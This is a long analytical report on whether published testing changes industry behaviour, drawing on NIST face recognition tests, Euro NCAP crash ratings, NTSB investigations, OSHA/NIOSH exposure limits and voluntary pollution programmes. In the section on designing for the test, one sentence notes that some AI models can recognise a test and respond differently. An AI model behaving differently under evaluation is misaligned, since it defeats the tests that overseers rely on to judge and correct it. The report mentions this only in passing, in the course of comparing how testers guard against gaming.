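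## The case for published tests and investigations: face recognition, crash ratings and transport accidents

A crash test gives a result for one model of car from a known maker, whereas the IPCC's finding about global emissions gave Dutch judges no figure for a single oil company. People who favour published testing argue that such results can change products even when no rule requires it. If a trusted body measures competing products in the same way and names their makers, buyers will avoid the worst ones, and makers will improve them to protect their sales.

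NIST tests face recognition software and publishes the results. Euro NCAP, a non-profit whose members include several European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, does the same for cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents instead of running tests, but it also publishes its findings and names who should act on them. There is good evidence that manufacturers respond to published tests, and fair evidence that cars with better ratings protect people better. But the Safety Board's record shows that an industry can resist making changes for decades when the remedy is expensive.

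### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software converts a photo of a face into a list of numbers, compares it with another photo's list, and produces a similarity score. The system's owner sets a threshold, and the software treats any pair whose score reaches it as the same person. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of one person, and a false positive is a match between photos of two different people. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but causes more false negatives, so a vendor could make either error rate look good on its own. NIST prevents this by setting each algorithm's threshold to give the same overall rate of false positives, and then comparing false negatives.

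NIST has tested vendors' algorithms continuously since 2017. Verification tests check whether two photos show the same person, and identification tests search a database for a match. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Still Face 1:1 Verification* (Grother and Ngan, 2017) sets out the entry rules. Any organisation worldwide can take part free of charge. It sends NIST a compiled program without the source code, and NIST runs the program on its own computers. The vendor keeps its methods secret, and buyers don't have to rely on the vendor's claims about accuracy.

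NIST keeps the test photos hidden because a developer who had them could train its software on them and score well without being any better at recognising new faces. NIST supplies no training images, forbids programs to adapt to the test data, and normally accepts one submission from each vendor every four months (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*). The limit on submissions matters because scores reveal something about the hidden photos. A vendor that could submit every day could try small random changes and keep those that raised its score. If a program tries to contact an outside server, NIST stops all tests for that organisation and deletes its reports. NIST (2026) has since used hidden data and named scores in a programme for testing AI models more broadly.

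Vendors can't hide a poor result either. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), they could withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST received their software. After that, NIST would publish all the results under the organisation's name. A vendor that expects to do badly can still choose not to take part, so the published rankings may make the industry look better than it is.

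NIST posts the verification results in an online table with error rates on seven sets of photos. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, a talk at a NIST conference, Klare (2025) observed that most people treat the table's default order as the ranking, although it uses only one of the seven sets. One company had the second-lowest average error but appeared fifth. Klare works for ROC, a vendor that competes in the tests and has an interest in how NIST orders the results. But the example shows that a tester can affect a company's reputation through a choice as minor as a table's default order.

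### The 2019 study of demographic differences

Before 2019, critics of face recognition often cited two studies of software that guesses a person's sex from a photo. The software had performed poorly on Black women, but neither study had tested face recognition itself. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) did, running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. The photos were US mugshots and images from immigration benefit applications, visa applications and border crossings.

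False positive rates often varied between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often varied by a factor of less than 3. In the good-quality immigration photos, false positives were most common among West African, East African and East Asian people, and least common among eastern Europeans. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates.

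These gaps matter because nearly every system uses one threshold for everyone. A door lock might wrongly admit 1 impostor in 100,000 when the impostor and the real employee both belong to the group with the fewest errors. If the rate is 100 times higher for another group, the same lock admits 1 impostor in 1,000 when both people belong to that group. In a search for shoplifters or suspects, a false positive instead harms an innocent person who resembles someone in the database.

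Grother and colleagues did not try to establish why false positive rates differed between demographic groups. But several algorithms from China had low rates on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. A few developers, including Idemia, had submitted identification algorithms with no detectable differences in false positives, so other vendors could no longer argue that large disparities were unavoidable.

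### What vendors and buyers did

NIST had been giving developers data on demographic differences since 2017, hoping they would fix the problem. Grother and colleagues thought that some might have done so, but that "a prime incentive" for developers in the tests was to reduce false negatives overall. Publishing the data had apparently not been enough, because developers worked mainly on the figures used to compare them.

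In July 2022 NIST gave them another figure to compete on when it published summary measures of demographic differences. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now lists the ratio of each algorithm's worst false positive rate to its best. A related measure divides the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of n numbers is the nth root of their product. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 100 false matches per million comparisons, the geometric mean is about 3.2 and the measure is about 32. Dividing by the ordinary average, 25.75, would give only about 4, because the worst group raises that average so much. An international standard published in 2024 requires the geometric measure, according to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025).

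Vendors soon began to advertise their results. That September Idemia announced that it had the most equal false match rates among the 100 most accurate algorithms, as Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports. In 2024 another vendor, Paravision, compared its false match rate for the worst-affected group with those of 25 leading competitors. The next best rate was more than five times higher, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias*. These announcements are good evidence that vendors compete on what NIST measures, but weak evidence about the industry as a whole, because a company with poor results has no reason to advertise them.

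NIST says that its tests are not a certification scheme, but Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* describes a NIST evaluation as "table stakes" for many public and private contracts, and some contracts explicitly require one. In practice, a vendor that wants those contracts has to take the voluntary test.

Some organizations used the 2019 study to defend face recognition. US Customs and Border Protection defended its own use of the technology and cited steps it had taken to make it reliable (HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*). A trade association that opposed bans on face recognition emphasized the sentence about undetectable differences (Biometric Update's *Biometrics group comes out swinging after NIST face scan report*). The sentence was accurate but described only some of the identification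 algorithms, whereas a ban would cover good and bad products alike.

Publishing test results also doesn't stop customers from using the software badly. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid could have consulted NIST's tables, but its facial recognition system produced thousands of false positives. In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection regulator, barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

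### Accuracy and disparities in the latest results

Face recognition is now extremely accurate in good conditions. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk, Grother (2026) states that a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the database contains a photo of the person that isn't too old and the search image is unaltered and reasonably clear. Grother compared two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, but algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. The remaining errors mostly involve very poor images, long gaps between photos, children and injuries, and the software is still poor at telling identical twins apart.

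NIST can take only part of the credit, because developers adopted deep neural networks during these years and would surely have done so without a government test. NIST probably gave developers a reason to keep improving on the tasks it measured, and gave small companies a way to prove that they had caught up with large ones.

Some of the tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the best products. Klare found that the top algorithms' accuracy on mugshots had barely changed in the three years to April 2025, while errors on faces turned more than 45 degrees from the camera had fallen by more than two-thirds. Klare also pointed out that NIST had no ongoing test for matching a phone selfie to an identity card, which banks do on a huge scale, so nobody knew which vendor did it best.

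Some products still have large disparities between groups. *Session 1* (Liguori, 2026), a summary of Grother's talk, gives error rates ranging from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 72 across groups, a difference of more than 200 times. NIST's 2025 guide to the identification results used 858,098 search photos and a database of 349,746 people. In one of its examples, East Asian women had about 200 times as many false positives as eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times that of eastern European women.

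Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 eastern European women. A search for an East Asian woman therefore had about 3.4 times as many chances to match the wrong person of the same sex and region. If false positives rise in proportion to those chances, a gap of about 60-fold remains. NIST warns that the ratios apply to this database and could differ in others.

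A buyer who reads the tables can therefore avoid the worst disparities, which would have been very difficult before NIST published them. But better algorithms help only when customers install them. Grother lists the continued use of old ones as a risk and recommends that buyers write regular upgrades into their contracts.

### Euro NCAP and its stars

Euro NCAP published its first crash ratings in February 1997, for seven small cars. Manufacturers objected that the criteria were too severe for any car ever to earn four stars for occupant protection, but the Volvo S40 did so that July. The Rover 100 had received only one star, and Rover stopped making it within about a year. Rover would probably have replaced the car soon anyway, because its design dated from 1980, but the rating is unlikely to have helped sales.

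In Euro NCAP's original frontal test, 40% of the car's width hit a crushable barrier at 64 km/h, much as in a collision with an oncoming car that had drifted across the centre line. European law was about to require a similar test at 56 km/h. Because a car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, Euro NCAP's test involved about 31% more energy ((64/56)² ≈ 1.31). Sensors in the crash dummies measured the loads on the head, chest and legs. Euro NCAP turned these measurements into points, deducted some for hazards the dummies happened to miss, and converted the total into stars.

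Since 2009 Euro NCAP has given each car one overall rating, which at first combined scores for adult protection, child protection, pedestrian protection and safety equipment. A car had to reach a minimum in every area, so a manufacturer couldn't offset poor pedestrian protection with a strong passenger cabin. Euro NCAP also raises its requirements every few years, which keeps pressure on manufacturers but means buyers can't compare stars from different years. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling much the same car.

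### Do the stars predict injuries?

A simple comparison of injury rates would be misleading, because people who buy safer cars may also drive more carefully. Swedish researchers reduced this problem by studying collisions between two cars. Let *a* be the number of crashes in which both drivers were hurt, *b* the number in which only the driver of the rated car was hurt, and *c* the number in which only the other driver was hurt. The relative risk in the rated car is then

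(a + b) / (a + c)

In an invented example with a = 40, b = 60 and c = 90, the relative risk is 100/130, or about 0.77, so drivers of the rated car are 23% less likely to be hurt than the other drivers. Both drivers were in the same collision, which removes many differences in speed and road conditions. The researchers also have to adjust for weight, because a heavy car protects its own driver partly by putting the other driver at greater risk.

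With this method, Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall found in 2002 that cars with three or four stars had about a 30% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than cars with two stars or no rating. They found no such difference for minor injuries. In 2010 Anders Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall compared five-star with two-star cars and found a larger benefit for worse injuries:

| Outcome | Lower risk in five-star cars than in two-star cars |
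|---|---|
| Any injury | 10% (plus or minus 2.5 points) |
| Serious or fatal injury | 23% (plus or minus 8 points) |
| Fatal injury | 68% (plus or minus 32 points) |

The estimate for deaths is very imprecise, consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about a third to nearly 100%. Tingvall also chaired Euro NCAP for several years, so independent replication is especially valuable.

A British study was less encouraging. In 2007 Maria Segui-Gomez and colleagues compared Euro NCAP's scores for separate parts of the body with injuries in detailed crash investigations from 1996 to 2005. Seat belt use, relative weight and the severity of the crash all predicted injuries, but the body scores did so only for the pelvis, thigh and knee in frontal crashes. These results don't necessarily contradict the Swedish ones, because the chest score may be a poor predictor of chest injuries even if cars with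 high total scores are safer overall. But they suggest that buyers should treat the rating as a rough guide.

None of these studies proves that Euro NCAP made cars safer. European law began to require frontal and side crash tests for new designs in October 1998, less than two years after the first ratings, and manufacturers were also improving airbags and seat belts for other markets. The better evidence for Euro NCAP's own effect is that manufacturers went well beyond the legal minimum. Within a few years they were aiming for four or five stars with most new models, though the law didn't require it.

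### Designing for the test

Manufacturers simulate the published tests many times before they build a car, and adjust its structure, airbags and belts to suit the tests. This is how ratings are supposed to work, as long as the changes also help in crashes the tests don't reproduce.

The clearest failure comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US body. In 2012 it introduced a test in which a narrow part of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. Many manufacturers strengthened their cars and earned good ratings. In 2016 the institute tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings, and only one performed well enough for a good rating. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the tested side. The institute began rating the passenger side the following year, which removed the reason to neglect it.

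Euro NCAP uses random checks to guard against the same problem. In its pedestrian tests, a manufacturer supplies predicted results for a grid of points across the front of the car. Euro NCAP tests a random sample of the points and adjusts the whole score if the predictions were too generous. The manufacturer doesn't know which points Euro NCAP will choose, so it has reason to make all of them safe. Crash testers also have an advantage because a car's structure can't recognise a test and respond differently, as some AI models can.

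### Accident investigations without enforcement

The National Transportation Safety Board has investigated US transport accidents since 1967 and has been independent of the Department of Transportation since 1975. It investigates every civil aviation accident and selected accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. Its investigators can examine wreckage, take records and issue subpoenas, so a company can't withhold the evidence. But the Safety Board can't ground an aircraft, write a rule or impose a fine.

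The National Transportation Safety Board relies heavily on the companies it investigates. The airline and the aircraft manufacturer usually join an investigation as parties and lend their engineers, who know the equipment best. This gives the companies a chance to influence the investigation, although the Board excludes their lawyers and writes the conclusions itself. Federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes companies more willing to cooperate but weakens legal liability, one of the main ways that published findings lead companies to change.

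Each investigation can lead to recommendations, which name the regulator, company or other body that should act. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to the department, and can refuse to carry them out if the response gives reasons. The Safety Board then classifies each response as acceptable or unacceptable and keeps the recommendation open until the recipient has acted or the Safety Board stops pursuing it. Anyone can look up a recommendation's status in a public database.

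The Safety Board has long reported that recipients accept more than 80% of its recommendations. That is impressive for a body with no power to enforce them, but the rate depends on whether open recommendations are included. Suppose the Safety Board issues 100 recommendations, closes 60 after acceptable action and 15 after unacceptable action, and keeps 25 open. The acceptance rate is 80% of those it has closed but only 60% of those it has issued. A change to a pilot's checklist also counts as much as a new braking system for a national rail network, and an acceptable action can be an alternative to the one the Safety Board proposed. The rate doesn't measure how many accidents the changes prevented.

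Automatic train braking took about 50 years to be adopted. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on in Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and the Safety Board soon began to press for systems that stop a train when its crew misses a signal or goes too fast. It put the technology, later known as positive train control, on its first list of most wanted safety improvements in 1990. Railways had a serious objection to the cost. When the Federal Railroad Administration eventually wrote a rule, it estimated that the costs would be about 20 times the safety benefits.

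The decisive change followed a collision in Chatsworth, California, in September 2008, when a commuter train driver who had been texting ran a red signal and 25 people died. About a month later, a new law required automatic braking on most main lines by the end of 2015. Congress later extended the deadline, and the railways finished only in December 2020. In 2015, eight people died when an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia where the system was not yet working. According to the Safety Board, automatic braking could have prevented more than 150 accidents since 1969, which killed more than 300 people.

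The Safety Board's persistence was still useful, because it gave Congress a specific remedy and decades of evidence for it when Congress suddenly wanted to act. But publicity alone had not persuaded the railways to adopt the remedy, because passengers can seldom choose between railways, and freight customers don't ride the trains. In the adoption condition, the reputational gain, R, was tiny, and the cost, C, was billions of dollars.

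### Evidence, names and an audience

All three bodies hold evidence that companies can't alter, either from a repeatable test or from access to the wreckage. They name the product or organisation in their findings and publish for people who can act on them. How quickly anything changes depends largely on that audience. Car buyers can choose another model the same day, and Volvo took only five months to earn the crash rating that manufacturers had called impossible, but rail passengers had to wait for Congress to act.

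The three bodies differ in how much they need a company's permission. Euro NCAP can buy a car from a dealer, and the Safety Board can issue a subpoena. NIST can test a vendor's face recognition software only if the vendor chooses to submit it. Most leading vendors do because customers ask for the results, so NIST's access depends on continued customer demand.

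## The sceptical case: influence borrowed from law and from large buyers

Almost 40 years passed between the National Transportation Safety Board's first calls for automatic train braking and the law that required it. Sceptics think this is what normally happens to expert advice that costs firms money. In their view, firms follow a technical agency only when someone else can punish them for refusing, as the Defense Department can when a contractor ignores NIST's security requirements. They also distrust the precedents offered to AI safety institutes, because these include famous successes such as the Cybersecurity Framework and Euro NCAP but leave out the guidelines that firms ignored.

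American workplace safety is a good test of the first claim, because one public body gives the advice, another has the power to enforce it, and the two have differed for a long time.

### Forty-two years for a dust limit

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created two agencies. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), in the health department, studies workplace hazards and recommends exposure limits. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in the Labor Department, sets the legal limits, inspects workplaces and fines employers. An employer who meets OSHA's limit but exceeds NIOSH's has generally broken no rule.

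Crystalline silica is a mineral found in sand, stone and concrete. Cutting or grinding these materials releases particles small enough to reach deep into the lungs, where they can cause cancer and silicosis, an incurable disease. ISHN's *OSHA occupational exposure to respirable crystalline silica* estimates that 2.3 million American workers breathe the dust, and says the Labor Department has known of the danger since the 1930s.

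OSHA set its first silica limits in 1971. Three years later, NIOSH recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over a workday of up to 10 hours, along with air monitoring and medical checks. OSHA gave notice the same year that it was considering a rule based on this advice, but no proposal followed (Beveridge & Diamond, *OSHA Amends Existing Standards for Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica*). OSHA finally proposed a rule in 2013 and completed it in March 2016. The new limit of 50 micrograms, averaged over eight hours, replaced limits of 100 in general industry and 250 in construction and shipyards (Crowell & Moring, *OSHA Publishes Long-Anticipated Revision to Silica Standards*, 2016).

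For 42 years, then, a construction firm could legally expose its workers to five times the maximum silica concentration that NIOSH, the government's research institute, recommended. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA releases long-awaited final rule on silica*, OSHA expected the 2016 rule to save more than 600 lives and prevent more than 900 cases of silicosis a year. If that estimate is roughly right, many firms were still exceeding NIOSH's limit four decades after it published its advice, though some may well have met it voluntarily.

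The adoption condition helps explain why. Ventilation and water sprays cost money immediately, but customers seldom asked how a contractor controlled dust, so qM was close to zero. Workers' compensation laws generally stop employees from suing their employer, which kept L low. Silicosis usually takes more than ten years to appear, and by then a worker may have changed jobs several times, so insurers and the public couldn't easily connect the illness to one firm.

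### The court and the 428 substances

Silica was one of hundreds of substances with old limits. In 1971 Congress had let OSHA adopt existing standards without hearings. Most of these limits came from a 1968 table by the ACGIH, a private association of workplace health specialists (Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, *Senco Products Inc*). After that OSHA had to go through full rule-making, and by 1989 it had issued only 24 standards for specific substances and three general health standards (Environmental Law Reporter, *AFL-CIO v. OSHA*, 1992).

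In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up in one step by reviewing 428 substances, mostly using the ACGIH's newer limits. It left 51 limits unchanged and raised one (OSHA, 1993), so it tightened or introduced the other 376. At its earlier pace of 24 substances in 18 years, those 376 would have taken about 280 years.

Industry groups sued, and so did the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, which objected to OSHA's procedure and to some of the limits. In July 1992 a federal appeals court struck down the whole standard. OSHA had to show for each substance that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that employers could feasibly meet the new limit, and the judges found too little evidence in the record. Seminario, a union official, told Multinational Monitor (1992) that the court's reasoning "was not incorrect" but that the judges should have kept the limits nobody had contested. In March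 1993 OSHA went back to enforcing the earlier limits.

The ruling supports the sceptics, because the experts had published their advice and the regulator wanted to follow it, yet employers still didn't have to comply. It also shows that a regulator can't always adopt an expert body's limits as they stand. The ACGIH had written its limits as professional guidance, and a list of numbers with brief reasons didn't meet a court's standard of proof. An agency that wants a regulator to use its work should therefore publish the evidence the regulator will later have to defend.

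NIOSH does have one certifying power, over respirators. It tests models such as the N95 mask and can refuse or withdraw approval. OSHA requires employers to use NIOSH-certified models wherever its rules call for a respirator, so a manufacturer whose mask fails loses much of its market. Certification would matter much less if OSHA dropped that requirement. The Eleventh Circuit, which had struck down the 428-substance standard, later upheld OSHA's respirator rule against challenges from the steel industry and occupational doctors. NIOSH could keep a bad mask out of most workplaces, but for four decades it could only advise on how much silica dust the air could contain.

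### A chemical industry programme without penalties

Case histories can't show what firms would have done without a voluntary programme, so sceptics also rely on statistical comparisons. The best-known comparisons concern Responsible Care, a chemical industry code that began in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own pollution targets and assessed their own progress. A board member of the industry's association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

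King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what a plant of its size and type would normally emit.

Dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. That slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for lasting differences between firms, so the evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did no good. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a comparison of members alone, before and after they joined,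 would have made the programme look like a large success.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that plants whose owners took part released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of reductions.

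The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimate that participation prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched similar plants, gave only 0.66 per 100, a fall of roughly 15% from the baseline rate implied by the first estimate, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. A plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the firm's own equipment and makes the news, which gave members a selfish reason to learn from each other how to prevent one.

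Critics of Responsible Care often recommended outside checks, and the association made third-party certification compulsory in 2005. Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared 1,136 plants inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*). An auditor can confirm that a firm has the required procedures, but that may make little difference if nobody penalises a bad result.

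The nuclear industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has a better reputation, but it had a regulator behind it. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its private assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Operators who ignored the institute knew it could go to the regulator again.

### The 33/50 programme

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991. It asked companies to help cut national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. The agency invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 accepted. Firms that joined got publicity, certificates and some technical help, and those that refused or dropped out faced no penalty. The EPA announced that the country had reached the 50% target in 1994, a year early.

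GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1994) questioned how much of this the programme had achieved. About 40% of the reductions reported up to 1992 had come before it began, and about 26% came from companies that hadn't joined. These two groups may overlap, so the reductions that participating companies made after the launch were between 34% and 60% of the total. Some of those would surely have happened anyway, because two of the 17 chemicals damaged the ozone layer and an international treaty was already phasing them out.

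Later researchers had better data but still disagreed. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) studied whole firms, while *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011) and *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Bi and Khanna, 2012) studied individual plants.

| Study | Sample | Comparison | Estimated effect of joining |
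|---|---|---|---|
| Innes and Sam | 319 manufacturers, 1989–95 | Firms that joined and invited firms that didn't | Total cuts worth over 45% of participants' 1990 releases |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 plants of 197 participating firms, 1991–95 | Plants that made their own commitment and other plants of participating firms | No significant effect in two of three main models |
| Bi and Khanna | Plants, 1988–95 | Participating and non-participating plants | Significantly faster reductions |

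Vidovic and Khanna conclude that participation wasn't associated with the fall in emissions, but only 126 of the plants they studied had made a commitment, so their estimates are imprecise. The first of their main models is consistent with participating plants emitting anything from about 75% less to 29% more. Their design would also miss any benefit that reached all of a company's plants equally, for example if head office ordered every site to change solvents. So their result is weak evidence that the programme had no effect.

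The evidence on which firms joined 33/50 is more useful to the sceptics. Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action under the Clean Air Act made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to take part. They also found evidence that the authorities scrutinised participants less afterwards, although the EPA had promised that joining would not affect enforcement. If they are right, 33/50 did reduce pollution, but partly because firms hoped for leniency from an agency that could inspect and penalise them, and NIOSH and NIST have no such leniency to offer.

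### How closely these programmes resemble a public agency

Responsible Care was probably weaker than a public agency because the association running it depended on the firms it was supposed to discipline, and antitrust law limited how far it could punish them. The programme also gave members a shared badge, which helped poor performers look like good ones. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical firm's accident did less harm to other firms after the industry set up the programme. The industry thus got much of the reputational benefit it wanted, whether or not its members polluted less. A public agency that publishes test results under each firm's name has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes firms easier to tell apart.

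The EPA, however, has much more power than a non-regulatory agency. If its voluntary programme produced results this hard to detect, a body without legal powers should probably expect less from a similar pledge. Neither Responsible Care nor 33/50 provides much evidence about published rankings or technical standards, which affect firms through their customers. The two programmes are closest to the voluntary commitments that companies make to a government about their own conduct, where the company decides what to do and largely how to do it. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) point out that policymakers like such schemes because they don't need an act of Congress.

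### Choosing precedents that succeeded

The sceptics' second claim is that people choose only successful examples, so they cannot tell whether the features those examples share made any difference. Suppose governments have published 200 voluntary guidelines and 20 became binding in practice. Someone studies those 20, finds that the agencies drafted 16 of them in open consultation with industry, and concludes that open drafting works. But if the agencies also drafted 144 of the 180 failures that way, the share is 80% in both groups and open drafting made no difference.

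The qualities often used to explain NIST's influence, such as its neutrality, technical skill and patience with industry, may be necessary for influence, but they clearly aren't sufficient. NIOSH also has expert staff and a long record of careful research, and OSHA still took 42 years to adopt the silica limit it recommended.

Sceptics also select their cases. In 1974, the year of the silica recommendation, OSHA cut the limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, from 500 parts per million to 1. It acted within months of reports that workers at a chemical plant had died of a rare liver cancer. NIOSH had also advised on vinyl chloride, and someone who chose that case would think the system worked very well.

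A fairer method is to list everything an agency has recommended and record what happened to each item. The Safety Board's public database makes this possible for transport. For NIOSH, a researcher could list every exposure limit it has recommended, note whether and when OSHA adopted it, and look for what the quick adoptions had in common.

### Three replies

Defenders of technical agencies reply first that some firms follow stricter recommended limits voluntarily. This is very likely true of large chemical and pharmaceutical companies, which employ their own specialists and often set internal limits. OSHA itself has told employers that many of its limits are out of date, and it lists NIOSH's recommended limits beside its own. But there is little good evidence on how many firms follow the NIOSH limits. Those that do may also be protecting themselves against future rules or lawsuits, in which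 case the law is still part of the reason.

A better reply is that experts often write the text that regulators later adopt. When OSHA needed hundreds of limits in 1971, it took most of them from the ACGIH's table, which made a private association's numbers enforceable under federal law. OSHA's 2016 silica limit of 50 micrograms equals NIOSH's 1974 figure. The match is only limited evidence of NIOSH's influence, because OSHA did its own analysis of risks and costs and might have arrived at the same number anyway, but NIOSH had put that number at the centre of the debate decades earlier. In both cases OSHA and Congress decided whether and when to act, but outside experts strongly influenced what employers then had to do.

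The third reply is that regulators and large buyers still need a sound technical document to enforce. The Defense Department had NIST's security requirements to use, whereas a court struck down OSHA's 1989 standard because the evidence behind it was too thin. I think this answers the claim that technical agencies are redundant, but the sceptics are still right on their main point, that an agency can prepare for a decision for decades without being able to bring it about.

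### Separating the agency's effect from the law's

To find out whether the agency or the law changed firms' behaviour, researchers need cases where one changed and the other didn't. The 1992 ruling created such a case, because several states that run their own workplace safety programmes kept the 1989 limits after the federal ones lapsed. Employers in every state could read the same expert advice, but only those in states that kept the limits were still legally required to follow it.

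Suppose that in 1992 workers' average exposure to some solvent was 8 parts per million in both groups of states. Four years later it is 7 where the limit lapsed and 5 where it stayed. Exposure fell by 1 without the legal limit and by 3 with it, so the limit accounts for 2 of the 3. The advice alone could have achieved at most roughly the remaining 1, since better equipment would also have reduced exposure. If exposure had fallen to 5 in both groups, that would count against the sceptical case.

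The distribution of measurements would also help. Many dust readings from before 2016 should fall just below 100 micrograms if employers in general industry were aiming for OSHA's old silica limit, or just below 50 if they were following NIOSH.

Timing alone is less reliable evidence, because firms may act on a recommendation when they expect it to become law. A researcher would need to compare years when a rule looked likely, such as those after OSHA's 2013 proposal, with years when it didn't. If firms moved towards NIOSH's recommended limit only when a rule looked likely, they were responding to the threat of a rule.

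The effects may also depend on each other. If advice alone reduced exposure by 5%, a law written without expert help by 10%, and the two together by 30%, half of the total reduction would come from the combination. No calculation could assign that half to either the agency or the law.

OSHA's inspectors have recorded exposure measurements for decades, so researchers could attempt several of these comparisons. The records are imperfect because inspectors tend to visit workplaces where they expect a problem. But they would be better evidence on this question than Responsible Care or 33/50, because the EPA could inspect both members and non-members of those programmes.

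## Does the influence survive political pressure and lost trust?

A technical agency without regulatory powers depends on people believing its findings and on its superiors letting it publish them, whereas a regulator that loses its reputation can still impose fines. NIST nearly lost its director in 1953 because a cabinet secretary disliked a test result, and it lost much of its credibility in 2013 because one of its cryptographic standards appeared to contain a back door. It recovered both times, with a lot of outside help. The US AI institute, which is part of NIST, has been under pressure since 2025. It still tests models, but in June 2026 administration officials told it to stop publishing the results.

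### The battery additive affair

Car batteries in the 1920s often failed because hard crystals of lead sulfate had built up on their plates, and many firms sold powders as a cure. The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then known, began testing these additives early in the decade and first condemned them in 1925, according to Martin (2025). In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a Californian entrepreneur, began selling a new one called AD-X2. It was a familiar mixture of magnesium and sodium sulfates, but Ritchie had a well-known chemist's endorsement and many customer testimonials, and he demanded an exemption from the Bureau's verdict.

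The Bureau tested AD-X2 repeatedly between 1948 and 1952, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no effect. Its scientists thought the benefit customers saw came from following the instructions, which told them to clean the battery's terminals, top up its fluid and charge it slowly. In February 1953 the Post Office relied on the tests to issue a fraud order, which stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

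Sinclair Weeks, President Eisenhower's new commerce secretary, had chaired the board of a company that used and liked AD-X2. Weeks got the postmaster general to suspend the fraud order. In late March an assistant secretary asked the Bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign, although Weeks and Astin had never met. Weeks complained that the Bureau had not been "sufficiently objective" because it ignored "the play of the market place".

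Scientists organised against the dismissal almost as soon as the news broke on 31 March. The American Physical Society and the Federation of American Scientists led the protest, and nearly 400 of the Bureau's staff threatened to leave with Astin. NIST says their departure would have doomed several militarily important programmes. The Bureau's visiting committee, outside experts whom Congress had established to oversee it, demanded Astin's reinstatement. On 17 April Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau's work. Two weeks later, the Physical Society's council declared that scientists must investigate problems without letting political pressure change their conclusions, as APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024) recounts.

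Astin had a harder time with the Senate's small business committee in June. Its Republican members couldn't believe that thousands of experienced customers kept buying a useless product, and they wanted a test under working conditions. Astin replied that a laboratory test is more practical because it keeps other conditions the same. If slow charging alone revives half of all weak batteries, a garage that adds the powder to 60 batteries and charges them slowly will see 30 recover even if the powder does nothing, and may credit the powder. Only a comparison with 60 untreated batteries charged in the same way would reveal the mistake. The senators were not persuaded, and in their final report they called AD-X2's effectiveness unresolved.

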